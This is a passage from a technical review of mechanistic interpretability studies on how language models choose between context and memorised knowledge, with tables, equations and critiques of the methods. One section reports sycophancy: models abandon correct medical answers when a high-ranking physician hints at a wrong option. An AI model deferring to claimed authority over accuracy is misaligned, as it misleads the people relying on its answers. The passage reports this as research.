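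When ReDeEP, the original detector, scored individual tokens, adding the parametric score to the context score raised the AUC on RAGTruth by only 0.01 to 0.02 across three Llama models. The gain was 0.04 to 0.10 when it scored longer chunks of text. The best token-level settings for Llama-3-8B used 30 of its 32 feed-forward layers, so the useful signal in that model was hardly confined to late layers.

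In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship for citations, where correct ones came with larger feed-forward outputs than hallucinated ones. They studied two Llama models writing long reports from up to 15 documents, and assessed whether each cited document supported the sentence. Because they consider the logit lens unreliable for this purpose, they measured the length of each feed-forward layer's output instead. They suggest that the layers were checking the document's evidence against stored knowledge.

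That explanation is speculative, because the length of an output doesn't show what it contains. The result doesn't directly contradict *ReDeEP* either, because a citation number such as "1" isn't a fact the model could have memorised. But it does show that strong feed-forward activity can accompany faithful use of documents, so researchers can't treat that activity alone as a sign that memorised knowledge is overriding the context.

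### Too much amplification, and a possible role for heads

The feed-forward intervention in *ReDeEP* changes the layers directly, so it avoids the scores' main weakness. But multiplying a layer's output by ten creates a residual stream that doesn't normally occur in the model. A truthful response could become less likely because the layer favours a memorised answer, or because the computation breaks down. The control layers make a general breakdown less likely but don't rule it out, since neighbouring layers may differ in how large their outputs are. Sun and colleagues measured only how likely the truthful response was, and didn't report whether a memorised answer took its place.

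A better test would start from hallucinated responses and weaken the late layers to see whether the document's answer came back. The mitigation method, AARF, comes close to this. When the detector flags a token, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the Knowledge FFNs, multiplying their contributions by 5 and 0.2 respectively in the RAGTruth tests. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the resulting answers more truthful overall. But because AARF changes the heads and FFNs together, the improvement could come entirely from the heads.

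An appendix to *ReDeEP* gives more reason to suspect the heads. Sun and colleagues split each document into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model hallucinated. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage contained the information that the response contradicted. The model had usually attended to the right passage, so they conclude that it lost the information afterwards.

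They suggest that copy-suppression heads may be responsible. In that case, attention heads would cause the late override, and no feed-forward layer would need to supply a memorised fact. Attention to the right passage doesn't prove that any head copied the answer. Some of the attention in that 77.5% could be part of the cause of the override, if it came from copy-suppression heads.

### What counts as unfaithful

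*ParamMute* applies the label "unfaithful" to answers the model gave without seeing a document. To build CoFaithfulQA, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question five times without any document, and kept the question if the same answer came up at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared that answer with the document, and it counted as unfaithful if both flagged a conflict.

In the Tesla example, "malaria" would count as unfaithful even if the model would have answered "cholera" after reading the document. The label therefore shows whether the model's memory is wrong, not whether memory overrode the context. When the unmodified model saw the documents, it gave the context answer on 63% of the "unfaithful" questions and the memorised answer on only 11%.

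The difference in activation between unfaithful and faithful responses is therefore mostly a difference between wrong and right memories. Questions that a model consistently gets wrong may be harder or more obscure, and that alone might activate more neurons.

The causal test has a related problem. Huang and colleagues reduced the output of the selected layers and measured the probability the model assigned to its own wrong answers. This probability fell steadily as they increased the suppression, which they take as proof that the layers drive unfaithful answers. But they compared the results with those of the unmodified model, and damaging a network in almost any way makes its usual answers less likely.

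The effect of suppression on faithful answers could help separate these explanations, but the appendix gives two conflicting versions of that result. According to one paragraph, suppression made faithful answers more likely, which would point to a specific effect. According to the next, it made them slightly less likely, which would be closer to general damage, although the effect was still weaker than on wrong answers.

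### Does it matter which layers are off?

A set of controls gives much better evidence. This table shows averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CoFaithfulQA.

| Version | Context answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Selected feed-forward layers off, no fine-tuning | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Fine-tuning, selected feed-forward layers off | 69.5% | 6.2% |
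| Fine-tuning, attention off in the same layers | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning, middle feed-forward layers off | 67.1% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning, random feed-forward layers off | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning, bottom feed-forward layers off | 62.3% | 7.2% |

The second row is the best evidence in any of the three papers that feed-forward layers help memorised answers override the context. With eight layers switched off and no further training, memorised answers fell by about two-fifths and context answers became more common. General damage to the model is unlikely to have caused both changes, because it should also make the model worse at reading the document.

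The other rows show how much the choice of layers matters. After fine-tuning, switching off the selected feed-forward layers lowers the rate of memorised answers by another 0.8 percentage points. Switching off attention in the same layers lowers it by 0.2 points, while switching off random feed-forward layers raises it by 0.2. Huang and colleagues' account predicts this order, but the differences are very small. Fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the memorised answers, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

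The results lack a random or attention control without fine-tuning. If the random condition also cut memorised answers from 11% to around 6%, the second row would be much weaker evidence that late feed-forward layers overwrite the context's answer.

Fine-tuning also accounts for most of *ParamMute*'s gain on ConFiQA. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with every layer left on, raised the average share of answers that followed the context from 15% to 67%, compared with 70% for *ParamMute*.

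The selected layers also do much more than recall facts, so it would be misleading to describe them as a memory store that a user can safely remove. With them off, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 10%, compared with 64% for ordinary fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues switched them back on, accuracy returned to 64%. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific knowledge, hardly changed (28% against 29%), but both scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to be good evidence about lost knowledge. Switching off ten or more layers also sharply reduced the share of context answers.

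The model still gave some memorised answers with the eight layers turned off. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of the final model's errors by hand and found that in 11 the model had answered from its own knowledge instead of the context. For 8 of those 11, it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row. Strongly memorised answers can therefore reach the output without these layers, perhaps through attention heads or other feed-forward layers.

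### Which answer replaced the correct one?

Ma and colleagues show that in 282 of their cases the correct answer ranked first and then dropped, but they don't show that a memorised answer replaced it. In their main example, the question is "How many episodes in season 5 of Curse of Oak Island?" The correct token ranks first in the middle layers, then falls, and the model outputs "5". They interpret this as memory overriding the document. But "5" also appears in the question, so the model could have copied it from there rather than recalled it from memory.

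To tell these apart, they would need to ask the model each question without the document and check whether its answer matched the one that won, but they don't report this comparison. Some of the winning tokens could be ordinary words that begin a sentence, such as "The", with the correct answer coming later.

The 128 reversals at the last step are especially hard to interpret. Late feed-forward layers generally lower the leading token's score, so the last layer could remove a narrow lead without containing any relevant fact.

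### A correction that would raise any token

CoRect's success doesn't confirm the explanation behind it, because the edit raises the chosen token's logit by construction. Suppose four feed-forward layers contribute +0.5, −1.0, +0.8 and −0.6 to the logit of "Rome", a total of −0.3. The edit cancels the two negative contributions and keeps the positive ones, so the total becomes +1.3. The same edit would raise the logit of "Milan", or of any other token that at least one layer had lowered.

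A layer can also lower a token's logit without suppressing that token. If it lowers every token's logit by 1.0, the probabilities stay the same, but CoRect would still treat the layer as suppressing "Rome". Comparing the layer's effects on "Rome" and "Paris" would avoid this. CoRect's formula also applies to all the layers, so an improvement doesn't show that the harmful layers are late ones.

Ma and colleagues justify the edit with an approximation in which additions to the residual stream pass unchanged to the output. If this were exactly true, the location of the edit wouldn't matter, and adding the same total to the token's final score would work just as well. In a real network, an early edit also changes the input to later layers, so location could matter. They don't test adding the same amount at the output or in randomly chosen layers.

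CoRect did work better than simply printing the chosen token, which sometimes produced fragments such as "Ciff Richard" for "Cliff Richard". On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, accuracy was also highest at $\alpha = 1$, where the edit exactly cancels the negative contributions, and fell at $\alpha = 2$. Both results suggest that raising the token's score moderately works better than raising it strongly. The peak at exact cancellation slightly supports the idea that late feed-forward layers overwrite the context's answer, but any method of raising a token's score might work best at some intermediate strength.

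### Correcting the output alone

Context-aware decoding offers a useful comparison because it improves faithfulness without touching any layer. It runs the model with and without the context, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\log P_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\log P_{\text{with}} - \alpha \log P_{\text{without}} + \text{constant}$$

The constant cancels when we subtract the two answers' scores, so the new preference margin is

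$$m_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\, m_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, m_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose the margin of "Rome" over "Paris" is −4.0 without the false sentence and −0.5 with it. With $\alpha = 1$, the new margin is $2 \times (-0.5) + 4.0 = +3.0$, so the model answers "Rome". The method works the same way whether "Paris" came from a feed-forward layer, an attention head or both.

Ma and colleagues compared the two methods using exact-match accuracy. NQ-Swap, with its substituted answers, is the dataset with the most direct conflict.

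| Model | NQ-Swap: no correction | Context-aware | CoRect | Six datasets: no correction | Context-aware | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 40.1 | 50.8 | 53.5 |

On NQ-Swap, changing only the output gives most of CoRect's benefit, and in Llama-3-8B it does slightly better than CoRect. CoRect's advantage is larger on the average of six datasets, which include ordinary questions and maths problems about tables, so it is a good general method. But if that advantage came from stopping memory from overwriting the context, we would expect it to be largest on NQ-Swap, where the two conflict most.

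### A method that trusts the late layers

Layer-contrast decoding takes nearly the opposite approach to *ReDeEP*. DoLa, the best-known version, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens that gained in between. In its simplest form, the new margin is the final margin minus the earlier one:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_L - m_l$$

If "Rome" leads by 3.0 in a middle layer and trails by 0.5 at the end, its margin after DoLa is −3.5, so the model answers "Paris" with more confidence than before. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual, and on the France prompt it would. On the Tesla prompt, where the document is right, it could strengthen the wrong answer.

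*ReDeEP* cites DoLa to support the view that deeper layers can confuse a model that already has enough context. Both methods assume that late layers add stored knowledge. DoLa relies on that knowledge and *ReDeEP* doesn't, but both approaches can be right, because DoLa suits questions where memory is the better source and *ReDeEP* deals with accurate documents. Evidence that late additions help with factual questions therefore supports the idea that stored knowledge is added late. It doesn't show which components add it, since late attention heads also extract memorised facts.

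### Why feed-forward layers learn frequent associations

Theory also suggests that feed-forward layers and attention favour different answers. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer model on sequences in which a trigger token appeared several times. Each sequence had its own correct token, drawn from 65 possibilities. Either that token or a fixed "noise" token followed each trigger, with equal probability.

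Across the training set, the noise token follows the trigger 50% of the time, and each ordinary token follows it less than 1% of the time. A component that receives only the trigger can therefore easily learn to predict the noise token, but predicting the correct token requires information about what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

The trained model showed the same division. It learned the noise token first, mainly in the second feed-forward layer, and then attention slowly learned to find the correct token. The complete model predicted the noise token about half the time, in line with its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the correct token with a probability of about 0.98.

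This looks very much like late override. Attention has retrieved the answer from the context, a late feed-forward layer promotes a frequent alternative, and removing that layer restores the context's answer. By analogy, if a prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, "Rome" is the context's answer and "Paris" is the frequent alternative, because it follows "The capital of France is" throughout the training data.

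The analogy has an important limit. The feed-forward layer learned a generic continuation that depends only on the last token, whereas factual recall requires combining a subject with a relation from earlier in the prompt. Chen and colleagues explicitly put factual recall in a separate category for this reason.

They illustrate this with Pythia-1B and the prompt "Madrid is located in". The full model gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" only 0.08. They then apply LASER, which simplifies a weight matrix by keeping only its strongest patterns and works best on fairly late feed-forward layers. This lowers the probability of "the" to 0.03 and raises that of "Spain" to 0.30.

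"Spain" is the memorised answer here, and no context contradicts it. The intervention helped the model recall a fact by removing a tendency to predict common words, so late feed-forward layers can suppress memorised answers too. If they make "the" more likely and both "Rome" and "Paris" less likely, the context's answer can lose first place without a memorised fact replacing it. This is one way the reversals that Ma and colleagues counted could arise.

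The division of labour between feed-forward layers and attention is also only a tendency. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with no feed-forward layers, attention also learned the noise association, in a separate part of its value matrix. This fits evidence that attention heads in larger models store some facts.

### Which of the four claims survive?

In a substantial number of cases, the context's answer ranks above the memorised answer in the middle layers, if the logit lens is accurate there. It is still unknown how often the context's answer then falls behind by the final layer.

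Huang and colleagues' result without fine-tuning makes it likely that some late feed-forward layers push the model towards its memorised answer, although "late" is imprecise because most of these layers lie between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. The parametric knowledge score adds little support because it doesn't show which answer a layer favours. Disabling late feed-forward layers had little effect in GPT-2 XL, so whether they push towards memory may also depend on the model or the type of prompt.

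**The context answer's own signal loses strength.** Models can attend to the right passage and still answer wrongly, which is consistent with this but would also happen if the heads never copied the answer. None of the three papers separates suppression from dilution, or from a rise in the competing answer.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that late feed-forward layers cause the final answer. Switching off eight of these layers prevented about two-fifths of memorised answers on CoFaithfulQA, so they probably mattered in many cases. Without a control that switches off other components, it is unclear how much of the reduction was specific to the layers Huang and colleagues chose.

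## Where in the network is the choice between context and memory made?

In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" at the answer position separate in the second half of the network. The answer becomes readable there, but the choice between context and memory may be made earlier. If early layers, such as layer 8, had added very little about France to the vector at "France", late heads would have little memorised knowledge to extract, and "Rome" would win in layer 25 as a result. Locating the choice therefore requires intervening at the entity's tokens as well as at the answer position.

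### What probes detect in the middle layers

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained two kinds of linear probe on the vector at the answer position. They trained the first to detect whether the passage in the prompt contradicted or supported the memorised answer. They trained the second, using only contradicting passages, to predict whether the model would give the context answer or the memorised one.

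In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the conflict probe did no better than chance in the early layers. It began to improve around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy in layers 13 and 14. The probe that predicted which source the model would use peaked later, around layers 16 and 17. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source.

Neither probe shows when the model chooses between context and memory, though. The model answers from memory much more often for some relations than for others, so a probe could predict whether it will do so fairly well just by detecting which relation the question asks about. On the main dataset, NQ-Swap, the conflict probe may detect that an altered passage is odd rather than that it contradicts memory. This is less likely because Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on coherent false passages.

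The paper also has some evidence on whether the later layers diluted the context answer more when memory won. If they did, the residual stream vectors should have been longer on those prompts, but their length was about the same whichever answer won. The vectors did have a more skewed distribution in the later layers when the model gave the context answer, with more of their size in a few large entries.

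### Switching the source with sparse features

In a follow-up, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, changed the vectors as well as reading them. Their method, SpARE, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. Collect the vector at the answer position on conflict prompts, separately for those where the model gave the context answer and those where it gave the memorised one.
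2. Keep the few features whose activity says most about which answer the model gave, and note which answer each one goes with.
3. To steer towards memory, subtract the context features and add the memory features. To steer towards context, do the reverse.

If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its current activity, the edit towards memory is

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(\sum_{i \in M} \max(\bar z_i - z_i,\, 0)\, f_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in C} \min(z_i,\, \bar z_i)\, f_i\Big)$$

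where $M$ and $C$ are the memory and context features, $\bar z_i$ is a feature's average activity when the model gives the matching answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The limits stop the edit from subtracting more of a feature than is there, or raising one above its usual level before $\alpha$ scales the change.

On NQ-Swap, the edits worked in both directions:

| Model | Layers edited | Memorised answers, before and after | Context answers, before and after |
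|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12–15 | 22%, 44% | 42%, 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13–16 | 27%, 48% | 43%, 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23–25 and 29–31 | 26%, 44% | 46%, 74% |

Among single-layer edits, those to the middle layers worked best, and a probe also detected the conflict between context and memory most accurately in these layers. So the model's choice between the two can still change at that depth, at least through outside intervention.

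However, the features don't act as a simple switch, because subtracting those for the unwanted source without adding those for the wanted source left the model giving neither answer. After an edit towards memory in layer 15, the conflict probe also immediately detected less conflict. The edit may have made the prompt look like one without a conflict, leaving the later layers nothing to resolve. Jiao and colleagues warned of a similar problem with patching.

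### Settling the conflict at the entity's tokens

Paraselli and colleagues looked for the choice at the tokens that introduce the entity. Each prompt begins with a false statement in text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", followed by a question that refers to the tower either by name or with a picture. They kept only cases where the model recognised the picture and recalled the true fact from both the name and the picture. For building locations in Gemma-3-12B, this left 224 of 5,410 prompts, so the results concern facts the model knows well.

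On those 224, the model gave the memorised location 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. The false statement and the memorised fact were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model processes the entity.

Their explanation depends on timing. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, early attention connects the name to the false statement, and the feed-forward layers that follow add less stored knowledge about the tower. This weaker subject enrichment leaves little memorised knowledge for late attention heads to extract. The model needs more layers to recognise a picture of the tower. By the time it has connected the picture to the statement, the feed-forward layers have already added the stored knowledge, and the model gives the memorised answer.

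They tested this in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B, using the relations where results differed most between naming the entity and showing it in a picture. They ablated the feed-forward layers at the entity's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time. When the entity was shown in a picture, this moved the preference margin strongly towards the context answer. The effect was largest in the early layers for Qwen and Gemma, and in layers 9 to 14 for Ministral. When the entity was named, the same ablation had much less effect, as would be expected if the context had already suppressed what those layers would add.

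If the model recognises pictures slowly, it isn't clear how its earliest feed-forward layers could already be recalling facts about the building in the picture. They may instead be helping to recognise it. Without them, the model might fail to identify the building and so fall back on the only location in the prompt.

The attention experiment gives stronger evidence. Paraselli and colleagues blocked the entity's tokens from attending to the false statement, from layer 0 up to a chosen layer, and left all other attention intact. The answer position could still attend to "Tokyo" directly, yet the margin moved a long way towards memory for named entities and only slightly for pictured ones.

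They then repeated the blocking but restored the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens to their values from the normal run. For named entities, this cancelled most of the shift. Blocking attention therefore changes the answer mainly by changing the feed-forward outputs, not because attention itself delivers the context answer to those tokens.

The shift in the margin has two possible explanations. In the normal run, the feed-forward layers at "Eiffel Tower" could be adding less information about Paris, or they could be processing the information from the false statement and adding more about Tokyo. Only the first is suppression of memory, but restoring the layers' outputs would cancel the shift in both cases. An experimenter could distinguish them by tracking the memorised location's score, rather than the margin, at the entity's tokens with and without the block.

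Two further experiments support the timing account. In one, the researchers ran the model without the false statement, took the vectors for a picture from the second half of the network, and inserted them into the first layer, so that the model had an already recognised entity from the start. The share of memorised answers fell to near the rate for named entities, whereas it should have risen if recognition only helped recall.

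In the other, they replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, so that the prompt said where "the entity pictured" was located. Questions that used the name now produced more memorised answers, and questions that showed the same picture produced fewer. A different picture of the same building reduced them less. This reversal fits the idea that suppressing the memorised answer depends on an early match between the two mentions, and it is hard to explain if pictures simply make models favour memory.

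Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap between named and pictured buildings, giving the memorised location only 4% of the time for named ones and 3% for pictured ones. Blocking attention moved its margin towards memory for both, so the larger model appears to suppress recall in time for pictures too. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a gap (35% against 56%).

Other results are harder to explain by slow recognition. Ministral-3-8B gave the memorised location for 89% of buildings identified by name, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B for 81%. Slow recognition can't be the reason there. Gemma-3-12B rarely gave the memorised birth year for either names or pictures, and ablating its feed-forward layers didn't move its answers towards the context at all. Asking the models to write down the entity's name and reason before answering should also have narrowed the gap between names and pictures,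 because the name would then be in text. The gap stayed at about 27 percentage points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral.

### A knob for choosing the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) explicitly tell the model whether to use the context or ignore it. Each prompt contains this instruction, a false statement and a question. Two prompts can therefore differ only in the instruction, with both the context's answer and the memorised one still available. Patching between them avoids Jiao and colleagues' objection, because context and memory conflict in both prompts.

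The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it followed both instructions reliably. They then copied attention outputs at the answer position from one prompt to the other and searched for the smallest range of layers that switched the answer. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough in both directions.

Those layers could carry the answer itself or only a signal for which source to use. Minder and colleagues tested this by reading the intermediate vectors with a patchscope, which inserts a vector into a separate prompt that gets the model to output the token the vector represents. After a switch to the context, the context answer remained improbable until after layer 24. So layers 12 to 16 seem to set the source, and later layers, apparently including layer 24, retrieve the answer from that source.

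In another test, the researchers patched in the memorised answer to a different question. That answer was highly probable between layers 17 and 23, and then attention in layer 24 lowered its probability again. Layer 24 appeared to be overriding the earlier answer, but it was still attending to the original prompt, so it may have been retrieving that prompt's own answer.

The same test compared attention with feed-forward layers. Copying the feed-forward outputs of every layer at the answer position gave the other question's memorised answer an average probability of at most 54%. Copying the attention outputs of just seven layers gave the same answer 86%. In this model, at least, the memorised answer reaches the answer position mainly through attention.

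Next, Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16 that holds the setting. They replaced only the part of the vector along $u$:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + u\,u^\top (h_s - h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ comes from the prompt they are changing and $h_s$ from the one with the opposite instruction. They kept the model fixed and trained the direction $u$ so that the patched model gave the answer the opposite instruction called for. They could then drop the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, to +6 for context and −6 for memory.

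A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 95% with written instructions and 83% with the knob. The same direction also worked in the model without this fine-tuning, which scored 73%. In the base model, the direction scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than written instructions. It also worked on two-step questions and on arithmetic with redefined numbers. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had their own knob.

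Because the direction was trained, it could work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, a risk Liu and Chen demonstrated. The direction also works in a model without the fine-tuning, which makes this less likely. The experiment shows that the direction can control whether the model uses context or memory, but the prompts used to find it told the model which source to use. Without such an instruction, something else may determine the source.

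### Swapping values that occur naturally

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether models use such a direction without being told which source to follow. They varied only how authoritative a false claim sounded. In one pair of prompts, the first says that the grass is definitely purple, and the second says that this is an unverified rumour. The model then chooses among twelve colours.

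The direction is the average vector for confident claims minus the average for hesitant ones, computed from prompts where the context was true. Context and memory agreed in these prompts, so a preference for context over memory couldn't directly shape the direction. Adding a large multiple of it in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the context on rumours from 14% to 76%.

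For the main test, they used only values that occur in normal runs. With $s$ as the direction scaled to length 1, they gave the rumour prompt the value from its confident partner, and the reverse:

$$h'_{\text{rumour}} = h_{\text{rumour}} + s\,s^\top (h_{\text{confident}} - h_{\text{rumour}})$$

They did this during the same run in eight layers spread over layers 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, and over layers 12 to 26 in OLMo 2 7B. Together, the two swaps closed 68% of the gap between confident and hesitant claims in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo.

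These percentages are twice the share of the wording's effect that an average swap carried. Suppose a model follows confident claims 90% of the time and rumours 10%. Swapping the whole effect of the wording would exchange the two rates, which counts as 200% on this measure. If each swap instead moves its rate by 27 points, the rates become 63% and 37%, and the gap shrinks by 68%. An average swap therefore carried about a third of the effect in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo.

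Random directions closed almost none of the gap. In Qwen, the authority direction did about seven times as well as the best control direction that followed the model's natural variation. The evidence for Llama and OLMo is weaker, since the authority direction did only 1.2 times as well as one kind of control in Llama, and only marginally better in OLMo.

Shih and colleagues then built a second task about what objects are made of, and tried each task's directions on the other. The table shows how much of the gap they closed in Qwen. (The colour result differs from 68% because it comes from a separate run.)

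| Directions learned from | Gap closed on colours | Gap closed on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
| Materials | 21% | 57% |

Directions therefore work much better on the task they came from, but the values along them transfer more easily. When the researchers kept the material directions but inserted values from colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap, and average values worked about as well as individual ones. A model may use a similar high or low setting in both tasks but store it along different directions.

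Adding more directions strengthened the effect on new colour questions. But two directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 control runs. The extra directions influence the choice, but there is little reason to think they represent authority.

A third experiment shows that a successful probe can be weak evidence of a causal effect. Shih and colleagues learned an authority direction from facts about states and tested it on countries, then did the reverse. The direction separated confident from hesitant claims almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But the largest effect of swapping values in any single layer was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states, compared with natural gaps of 0.454 and 0.492. They didn't try swapping several layers at once in this experiment, as they had with colours, so a distributed effect remains possible.

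### Late competition and late authority effects

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) places the decisive competition in layers 17 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. The contexts it tests are irrelevant to the question rather than in conflict with what the model has memorised. For example, the model answers "French" when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when a sentence about the Honda Civic comes first.

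When the answer influenced by the context won, the logit lens showed it overtaking the answer based on the question by layer 24. Patching showed that information from the context reached the answer position from layer 17 onward. Blocking attention to the context in layers 17 and 24 changed 465 of 1,000 answers to the one based on the question, while blocking attention to the question in those layers changed 225 of 1,000 to the one influenced by the context.

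The prompts were selected so that both kinds of answer were among the model's top three, so the two were probably close in many cases. Blocking the context also removes one of the competing answers instead of changing how the model chooses between them. The result shows where the context influences the answer, which may not be where the model makes the choice.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) also report a late effect in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, but in the opposite direction to late override. They gave models medical exam questions with a hint that someone of a stated rank favours a wrong option. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15% on questions it had answered correctly without a hint. The same hint from a first-year medical student reduced accuracy much less.

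The critical layer here means the first layer from which the hinted option stays ahead of the correct one under the logit lens. It was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. By definition, this layer marks where the new answer becomes readable.

Joswin and colleagues argue that the correct answer is erased there. Probes trained on prompts without hints could identify the correct option with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 5% after the critical layer in Gemma. However, without a hint, the model was about to give the correct option anyway, so the probes may have learned to detect its upcoming answer. If so, they should fail whenever that answer is wrong. In one example, the model still worked out the right physiology under the hint and then picked an option that contradicted it, so the knowledge had not disappeared.

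The intervention also doesn't pinpoint the layer where the hint's information arrives. For each question, it added the difference between the hinted and unhinted vectors to the unhinted vector, which produces the hinted one. This flipped 63% to 82% of answers. The answer position therefore usually holds enough information by the critical layer to produce the hinted answer, but could have received it in any earlier layer. Adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect, perhaps because the hints pointed to different options and the differences cancelled out.

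### Can early settlement and late override both hold?

Several of these experiments used versions of the same 32-layer Llama model, so their results can be put in order:

| Layers | What happens at the answer position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 | Attention brings in the setting for which source to use | Minder and colleagues |
| 13–14 | A probe detects the conflict best | Zhao and colleagues |
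| 13–16 | Editing sparse features changes the source | Zhao and colleagues (SpARE) |
| 16–17 | A probe best predicts which answer will win | Zhao and colleagues |
| 17 | The hinted answer overtakes the model's own | Joswin and colleagues |
| 17–24 | The context's influence arrives and may take the lead | Cheng and colleagues |
| 24 | Attention fetches the selected answer | Minder and colleagues |

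The prompts and training differ, but the order is fairly consistent. Information about which source to use comes before the answer itself.

Late changes also occur in other models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patched the residual stream in five models that handle images and found that the decisive layers began between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied conflicts between an old and a new fact in memory and found that patches in the first 60% of the network almost never changed the answer. Late timing is therefore not specific to conflicts with the context, and may mostly reflect when answers reach the end of the prompt.

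None of this rules out an earlier influence at the entity's tokens, because a change at "France" can affect the answer position only once attention carries it there. Suppose that attention has given "Rome" a lead of 3.0 by the middle layers, and late heads then extract "Paris" from the vector at "France". Let $g$ be the share of normal subject enrichment that remains after early attention to the false sentence. With invented numbers, the final margin is

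$$m = 3.0 - 5.0\,g$$

If the context suppresses most of the enrichment and $g$ is 0.2, the margin ends at +2.0 and the model answers "Rome". If $g$ is 1, the margin ends at −2.0 and the model answers "Paris". The late heads work in the same way on both prompts, and the different outcomes come from what happened earlier at "France". The second case still looks like late override, because "Rome" led in the middle layers, late heads reversed the lead, and removing those heads would restore "Rome".

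So the choice can be made early and still be overridden later, if the early layers only weaken the memorised answer rather than eliminate it. The evidence favours this account. Minder and colleagues brought back the memorised answer by intervening only at the answer position in layers 12 to 16, even though the model had read the question with an instruction to follow the context. Li and colleagues intervened on a few attention heads and recovered most memorised answers even when the context contained false paragraphs. In both cases, enough of the memorised fact must have survived for later layers to use.

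The two accounts would conflict if the late push towards memory were equally strong however much enrichment took place. An experimenter could check this by blocking early attention from "France" to the false sentence, then measuring what the late heads and feed-forward layers contribute. If what happens in the early layers determines how strong the late override is, the late components' push towards "Paris" should grow by about as much as the final margin falls.

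## Does the same override occur with images, examples and instructions?

A prompt can conflict with what a model has learned without stating a false fact. For example, a picture can show a blue strawberry, worked examples can have the wrong labels, or an instruction can forbid the obvious answer. Late layers affect the outcome in all three cases, but they don't always push the model towards what it memorised. When worked examples have the wrong labels, late attention heads push the model towards the labels in the context.

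### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

A model that handles images turns each picture into a series of vectors, which pass through the same layers as the text. A picture can therefore take the place of the false sentence in the France prompt. (In the experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, where slow recognition of pictures helped memory win, the picture only identified the entity and the false claim was in the text.)

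In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B on more than 430 prompts each, using pictures of absurd scenes. One example pairs a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with the text "The wolf is howling at the", which the models complete with "moon" if there is no picture. When the pictures were included, the usual word scored higher than the pictured one on only 27% of prompts for LLaVA and 24% for Gemma.

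To find out which components favoured each answer, they projected the output of every attention block and feed-forward layer through the unembedding and counted how often the usual word scored higher. As late override predicts, attention blocks mostly favoured the picture and feed-forward layers mostly favoured common knowledge, with the strongest preferences near the end of the network.

However, this count doesn't measure how much each layer contributes. A layer that favours "moon" by 0.01 on 90% of prompts ranks above one that favours it by 2.0 on 70%. When Ortu and colleagues intervened on the last three feed-forward layers, the answers hardly changed.

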